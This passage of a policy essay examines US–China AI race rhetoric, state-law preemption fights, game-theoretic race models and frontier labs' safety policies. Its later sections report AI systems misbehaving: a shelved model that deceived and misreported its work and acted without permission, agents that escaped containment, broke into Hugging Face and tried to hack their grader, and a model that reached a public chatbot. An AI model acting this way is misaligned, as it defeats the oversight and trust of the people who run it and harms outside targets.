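Abiri's case is weakest on the second assumption. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, attract investment and often help companies innovate, citing environmental standards for cars. But much of the research on this comes from environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges, and a frontier lab is not much like a car factory. The effect must also depend on the rule. A company can publish a safety plan in a few weeks, but needing a licence before every release could delay a model for months. The Chinese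 government seems to agree, since in July 2023 it dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, though it kept security assessments and political controls on content. Abiri presents this as a milder Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, but it also suggests that some rules do slow firms down.

Abiri objects to the third assumption on the grounds that rivals soon acquire the same capabilities, so the country has accepted a lasting danger for a temporary gain. Abiri lists cyberattacks and disinformation as the near-term dangers, followed by easier access to biological weapons and eventually AGI that nobody can control. The paper's title refers to the mutual deregulation that follows if both governments reason this way. Each removes safeguards because it expects the other to, and both end up less safe.

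Whatever its merits, the race argument has been surprisingly easy for American legislators to resist.

### SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle AI risks that affect national security.

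Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected to its design, saying that it singled out the largest models regardless of what people used them for and could give the public a false sense of security. He also had an obvious local interest, since many of the companies are in California. Lobbyists may have stressed China in private, but the veto is easy to explain without that. A year later, when talk of a race was more common, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The difference between the two bills explains his decision to sign better than any change in how he saw China.

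### The attempts to block state laws

In Washington the China argument was much more prominent. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House for a national framework that would override state rules on AI. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of laws risked "undermining America's leadership position". In May the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The same month, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group calling the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

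The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they had lost. Even so, the race argument failed under very favorable conditions. Republicans controlled both chambers, the president wanted the measure, and its sponsors had attached it to a bill that Congress was determined to pass. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, did much to defeat it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Her public objections were about children and the musicians and other artists whom her state's law protects.

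Many of the senators who voted against the moratorium believed that the United States was in an AI race with China, but they rejected the conclusion that states should stop regulating. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat at Cruz's hearing, said at the hearing that "we want to win against China". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had warned that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

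Republican leaders tried again later in 2025, with the annual defence bill, and failed again. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. It directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the effort, which had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

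Sacks said the White House was responding to a patchwork of 50 state regimes that could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". An executive order needs no votes in Congress, so the argument had to persuade only the president and his advisers, who may not have needed persuading. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI safety, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. An administration with those views would probably have cut AI rules even if China had no AI industry. Abiri concedes in a footnote that the pattern predates AI, since technology companies had long argued that they would lose their competitive position if they were regulated.

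Lobbyists can also make a practical case to Congress for one national law without mentioning China, because complying with different rules in California, Colorado and Illinois costs companies money. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, combined the two arguments at a discussion in May, calling a patchwork of state laws a threat to innovation and to American competitiveness. If Congress eventually overrides state laws, it will be hard to tell whether the practical argument or the race argument persuaded lawmakers.

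By 2026, supporters of a national AI law were relying on more than warnings about China. The White House's March blueprint emphasized protecting children and holding down electricity bills. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans, admit independent auditors every six months and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. That the sponsors offered so much regulation in exchange for the freeze suggests that fear of China was not enough to pass it.

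The race argument is more successful when the policy is aimed at China. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 63% of voters wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries. In November 2026, members of both parties were pushing for stricter chip export controls in the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Advertisements and super PACs

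Technology companies were warning about China before they had AI models to protect. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook later helped to fund the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements making much the same case against antitrust bills. The best-known of those bills died in 2022 without a vote of the full Senate. The advertisements may have made no difference, because the companies had also lobbied heavily by other means and some Democrats had their own doubts about it.

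The largest campaign on AI is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in 2025. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz reportedly gave $25 million each, according to The Next Web (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a backer. In its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), the network promises to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". An offshoot, Build American AI, runs ads supporting federal rules in place of state ones.

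China appears less consistently in the election advertisements. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, one of the network's super PACs promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who supported investment in technology to "defeat China". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the advertisement did not mention AI. In Manhattan, super PACs tied to OpenAI's investors campaigned against Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored New York's law on frontier models. In an early advertisement quoted by WYSU (2026), they argued that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation. The advertisers presumably thought that China would appeal to Republican primary voters in Texas and that AI would not.

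The spending has bought little so far. By late June, AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections. Nearly $28 million of that came from groups that favour safety rules, and $22 million came from Leading the Future and its allies. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies had got very little in return across 35 elections. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, though Leading the Future still had $31.5 million to spend.

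In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In NBC's exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But midterm elections usually go against the president's party, and the poll answer doesn't show which side of the AI debate those voters were on. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may now move faster on AI than Congress.

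## How hostility between rivals weakens safety: a worked model

An AI company can be careful even when no law requires it, by testing a model for longer or holding it back. Critics of race rhetoric think competition weakens this voluntary caution, and does so fastest when the competitors fear or dislike each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of this idea. Critics still cite it, though their opponents can also make some use of its central formula.

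### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

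A government can have high enmity (e) in this sense without hating its rival, if it believes that the winner would dominate the world for good. Talk of a finish line can therefore raise enmity as much as insults can.

### Two teams that know where they stand

Suppose there are only two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If both took the same precautions, the leader would win, so the follower can win only by being less careful. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower has to set its own level just below s − Δ.

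The follower has two options:

- It can overtake. Its AI is then safe with a probability of almost s − Δ, and a safe victory is worth 1, so this option is worth about s − Δ.
- It can stay behind. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

Overtaking is better for the follower when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader who is more careful than Δ/e therefore gives the follower a reason to cut corners and win. The most careful the leader can be without doing so is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. This gives s = min(1, Δ/e), the same formula as Armstrong and colleagues. It describes a Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

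| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.25 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. The same team wins in both cases, but at the higher enmity it gives up most of its precautions to stay ahead. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody can measure real leads or enmity on these scales.

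Now suppose that escalatory rhetoric doubles enmity from 0.25 to 0.5, but also persuades the government to help its AI industry enough to double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4. The chance of disaster is still 20%, because Δ/e has not changed. In this model, rhetoric makes AI safer if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity, and more dangerous if it does the reverse. Critics and defenders of the rhetoric can therefore both accept the model and still disagree, because critics think the rhetoric mainly raises e and defenders think it mainly raises Δ.

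The effect also depends on whose enmity increases. The paper gives every team the same e, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. The leader's own enmity makes no difference, because the leader can always beat the follower with a safer AI than the follower's, and would rather do that than lose, however friendly it feels. If an American lab leads and a Chinese lab follows, the American lab cuts corners because of how bad an American victory looks to the Chinese lab, and American hostility reduces safety by making that victory look worse. When the teams are unsure of their positions, however, each team's own enmity affects its choice, because any of them might be behind.

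### More knowledge and more teams

The paper's oddest finding is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. To show this, it assumes that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. With µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
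|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions, while a team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one middling level of safety for every case. Adding teams increases the danger throughout this table. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and lowering enmity by building trust or agreeing on common aims.

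The finding about information probably does not apply to today's companies, because the teams in the model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can do best by stopping until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

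In that setting, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Companies that watch each other's releases and revise their plans every few months resemble these firms more than they resemble teams making a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh model the players as firms that care only about profit, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

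### A dilemma or a failure of trust

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team wants to be first and models only how careful each team will be. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine when a country would want to race at all. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, because it can still adopt the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still gets AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

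A country that accelerates while the other does not gains an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B) but bears the cost c. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than c, they are in a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable as long as each expects the other to hold back.

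For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that the extra value is 2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, instead of the 6 each they would have got from restraint. If c is 3, a country that breaks the truce gets 5 instead of 6, so it has no reason to break it. But if its rival has already accelerated, it gets 3 by accelerating too and only 1 by holding back.

In both games, a country accelerates if it believes its rival will. Critics can therefore argue that a false belief that China is sprinting to AGI could become self-fulfilling, even without hostility. Abraham and colleagues conclude that governments would need ways to verify what their rivals are doing. Katzke and Futerman likewise call superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because its dangers give both sides a reason to prefer joint restraint.

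However, the RAND paper may make racing look more reasonable than it is, because it assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, a country gains no safety by holding back once its rival has accelerated. If two accelerated programmes are more dangerous than one, a possibility the paper includes in its list of limitations, the country would still gain some safety by holding back.

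The paper also has a version played over many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If officials think AGI is a year away, they expect to have little time to gain those benefits or to punish a rival who cheats. Even sincere predictions of imminent AGI can therefore make a truce harder to keep.

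### Where the simple model goes wrong

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race with one winner, whose safety level determines the outcome for everyone. If AI has no finish line, as Arbel and Tokson argue, coming second is much less of a loss. The model can represent this with a lower e, and the RAND paper does so by giving the second country its own payoff. Each change reduces the pressure to cut corners but doesn't make racing harmless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) keeps a winner's advantage but lets luck affect who wins, so a lead improves a country's chances without guaranteeing victory.

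A similar calculation shows how much the size of the prize matters. Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster 0, so that W measures enmity. If two evenly matched countries both pause, the outcome is safe and each has an equal chance of eventually winning, so each expects 1 − W/2. Suppose one of them could break the pause and be certain to win, but with only an 85% chance of a safe outcome. It would then expect 0.85, so it should keep the pause whenever W is below 0.3.

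The assumption that safety always slows development is also too strong. Abraham and colleagues point out that a rushed programme might lose time by causing small accidents and a public backlash. Customers also want some of what safety researchers want, such as an AI agent that tells them truthfully what it has done. But a two-month test delays a release by two months unless the company can do other work in parallel.

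The model also keeps enmity fixed during the race, though trust and fear can change in response to what rivals do. Enmity is only one reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into impatience for the rewards, harm that falls on other people, and the contest between rivals. A company on good terms with its competitors would still have the first two reasons to take too much risk.

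*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. In the experiment, paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round.

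The researchers expected people facing higher risks to be more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. The opponent's last move predicted participants' choices, but their general attitudes to risk did not. In the fullest analysis, which covered 338 people, an opponent's unsafe choice raised a participant's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by roughly 80%.

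The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks, but the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers looked for it only after their planned tests had failed. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that everyone shares. The experiment is consistent with the idea that people cut corners because they see a rival doing it, even without deep hostility.

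### What companies have written down

The published safety policies of two frontier labs contain something close to the model's logic. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as updated in April 2025, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not rise. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

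Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explicitly ties one safety commitment to having a lead. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic comes to "no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the model's terms, Anthropic has promised a high s when Δ is large and less when Δ is small.

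Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This reasoning resembles the RAND paper's assumption that holding back does little good once a rival has accelerated, and it has the same weakness, since every lab can make the same argument about the others. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi read the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did so first.

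The change is less abrupt than that reading suggests. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The current policy also has some restraints. Anthropic promises to match competitors' safety if they all have strong measures, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that is based partly on the model adding little to the danger others have already created.

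These clauses are good evidence that labs expect competition to affect their safety decisions, but much weaker evidence that competition has already made a lab release something dangerous, because a company may never use the freedom it has given itself. Anthropic says it has not yet faced the situation it is preparing for, in which it would pause while less careful rivals carried on.

Government officials have been blunter. Pete Hegseth said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", then asserted that slowness was riskier than imperfect alignment, according to Arbel and Tokson. Arbel and Tokson also quote Vice President Vance's fear that an American pause for safety could leave people "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Hegseth's statement was more than rhetoric, since it accompanied an order to integrate AI into military systems, but it doesn't show which tests anyone skipped.

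### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, contrary to what the simple model would predict, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI system built to carry out complex tasks with little human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had fallen short in tests of whether it followed human intentions. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

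OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, at a time when it was competing hard. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision shows that a lab under pressure can still refuse to release a model.

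OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since businesses will not want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. The company had also been embarrassed that summer, when two of its models escaped containment and broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorised behaviour.

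A less famous decision that month is probably better evidence of restraint. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be training offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI then suspended some work on its most powerful models, including training that used external tools, until it had added precautions. Holding back a flawed product protects a company's reputation, but suspending training also delays future models.

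Fudenberg and Koh's model explains this behaviour better than the older one, because in it even selfish firms may slow down when the shared danger is high enough. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, though they gave up nothing by doing so.

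### Chinese rivals or American ones

If the model has several followers, the leader's safety level can't exceed the smallest Δ/e among them, because the leader has to worry about whichever follower is most tempted to overtake it. The best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, while Arbel and Tokson note that the leading labs change places on the leaderboards every month. If we take the leads to be six months and one month, Chinese labs would put more pressure on the American leader than its American rivals do only if their enmity were more than six times as great.

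A second American lab might not much mind if the first built a safe superintelligence, while Chinese leaders might fear it greatly. But an American lab that comes second could lose its investors and best researchers, so its enmity can hardly be close to zero. Domestic competition probably has more influence than China on when an American lab releases a model. The safety policies fit this, since their clauses refer to competitors in general and not to China. Splitting the industry among more companies may also make matters worse, since *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) finds that fragmentation shifts an industry's resources towards speed.

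For officials in Washington, the rival really is China, and they can slow all the American labs at once, which no single lab can do. A rule that delayed every American release by two months would keep the American labs in the same order and still leave them about four months ahead of China, perhaps more, since Chinese labs learn partly from American models. It would also remove much of the domestic pressure to skip tests. Opponents of such rules often invoke China, so race framing may weaken safety mainly by discouraging the government from relieving the pressure that American companies put on one another. Arbel and Tokson add that a lab that wants to neglect safety anyway can use the race as a "convenient alibi".

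## How Beijing hears the language of an AI race

Chinese officials and state journalists read American speeches about an AI race. Critics argue that these speeches make agreement on AI safety harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that the aggressive American approach could start a conflict and is holding up a global framework for AI safety. The autumn of 2026 was a good test of this argument, because within three months Americans and Chinese exchanged some very harsh words about AI and their governments also held talks about its dangers.

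### The spiral and deterrence models

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another, is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fortress alarms neighbouring states less than tanks do, because it can't move. Frontier AI meets the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software can help to repair American power stations or to break into Chinese ones, and outsiders can't see which use its owner intends. It is less certain that AI makes attack easier than defence, since defenders can use the same models.

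Jervis described two models of how states react to threats in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security. Each knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes the other knows it too, so it takes the other's preparations as a sign of aggression. Threats then provoke more threats, as many historians think they did in Europe before 1914. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and looks for weakness in the other. Concessions encourage it to ask for more, as the Munich agreement of 1938 encouraged Hitler, and only firmness holds it back.

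The models recommend opposite policies, and the choice between them depends mainly on what the rival wants. Someone who thinks China wants security and growth will expect talk of winning to provoke it. Someone who thinks China wants to dominate will expect softer talk to tempt it. How Beijing behaves should give some indication of who is right:

| Situation | Spiral model predicts | Deterrence model predicts |
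|---|---|---|
| Washington makes threats or adds restrictions | China retaliates or speeds up | China gives way |
| Washington makes a concession | China makes one in return | China accepts it and demands more |
| Chinese leaders confer in private | They worry about American domination | They look for American weakness |

Outsiders almost never get the third kind of evidence. The other two kinds can mislead, because a government may retaliate only to improve its bargaining position. Perhaps neither model fits, since China's published AI plans are mostly about its own economy and Beijing may carry on with them whatever Washington says.

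### An essay written for Washington

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet.

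The essay rejects the idea that a slowdown would have been useful in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI goes wrong. Amodei thought that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
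- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four levels within the third step, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei thought a full pause was unlikely.

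China limits how far the plan can go. Amodei thinks labs in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If the lead is six months, American labs can spend at most six months on extra safety work. That is why Amodei wanted to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). The essay recommends that Washington stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and penalise distillation.

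Amodei also agreed with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei predicted that projects linked to the Communist Party would take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding. He added that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

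Amodei uses race framing to argue for a slowdown, which is unusual. He was probably thinking of readers in Washington, where anyone who proposes slowing down has to explain why China would not win. Citing Bessent to them was shrewd, since he manages the administration's relationship with China on AI. But an argument that reassures Washington this way is bound to alarm Beijing. Under Amodei's plan, every advanced chip that China obtains shortens the time American labs have to work on safety, so Americans become safer by keeping China behind.

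In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci objected to the tone. Falcucci accepted that the export controls might be sound but thought it unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate, and would have put more emphasis on what both countries stand to lose. The letter cites a study which found that hostile descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though Falcucci admits that the study was not about leaders. But in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment, a passage about beating China had no measurable effect on support for cooperation.

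Other lab heads quickly supported the call to slow down. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. As Outlook India points out, neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan, so their replies are poor evidence that they shared Amodei's view of China.

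### The replies from Beijing and the White House

In Beijing, the passages about China attracted most of the attention. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asking all parties to work together. An editorial in the state-run Global Times had been harsher the day before, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI".

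The Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI while openly trying to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as something that settles national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". If Chinese officials think this way, they will treat an American executive's opinions as a guide to American strategy. Other Chinese analysts dismissed the essay as an attempt to protect Anthropic's business, and the Global Times reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had said much the same in Washington.

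Xiang is right that the two aims conflict, but rivals have combined them before. In May 1972 Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading, and less than three weeks later signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation (SALT) agreements in Moscow. Those agreements, however, left the Soviet Union roughly equal to the United States. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib still recommends that Washington use the threat of throttling to get an agreement that binds both sides. This draws on both of Jervis's models, since the threat is meant to get China to negotiate and the fairer terms to make an agreement acceptable.

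Each side also thought the other was more unified than it was. Stan notes that the commerce ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as White House policy. In the other direction, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, when it came from a newspaper editorial. Jervis thought this error was common in international politics. Governments know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own statements, but tend to see the other side's as parts of a plan.

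White House policy that week was close to the opposite of Amodei's. On 13 September President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day he described efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He repeated the "whoever wins" slogan on 21 September and then told the United Nations that his government rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI (Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*, 2026).

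Yet Trump had also reversed decisions that would have limited sales of advanced chips to China. NPR's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026) attributes this to a wish to sell more American chips abroad. Chinese officials were therefore dealing with a president who wanted to speed up AI development and sell them some chips, while an executive wanted to slow development and cut off their supply.

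The New Indian Express argues that the president's slogan could still do harm. It draws on a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In the model, the outcome depends partly on how much the winner gains and how much both countries would lose if AI escaped control. The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer agreements are worth keeping. Trump's slogan in effect presents that advantage as the largest possible, as does Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

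In the same model, a leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. If the model is right, Amodei's warnings about runaway agents were more likely to slow China than his chip controls. But a slogan affects the follower's decision only if the follower believes it, and Chinese leaders have other sources of information about what AI can do.

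### What the 2026 summits produced

Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They could build on a November 2024 agreement between the Biden administration and Beijing that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. By September 2026 the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners were also discussing AI, mainly its effects on financial stability and misuse by criminals and others, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

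Trade dominated the May and September meetings. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, together they produced new bodies to manage trade and investment, a plan for tariff cuts, an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and a promise to communicate better about AI risks. The most specific result on AI came in September, when the two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

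The two governments made this agreement within two weeks of the "Cold War playbook" editorial and the "SICK conspiracy" outburst, and days after Trump repeated that whoever wins AI wins. Race rhetoric therefore does not always prevent them from cooperating.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was a harder test because Washington had just gone beyond rhetoric. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. At the meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"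 for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition.

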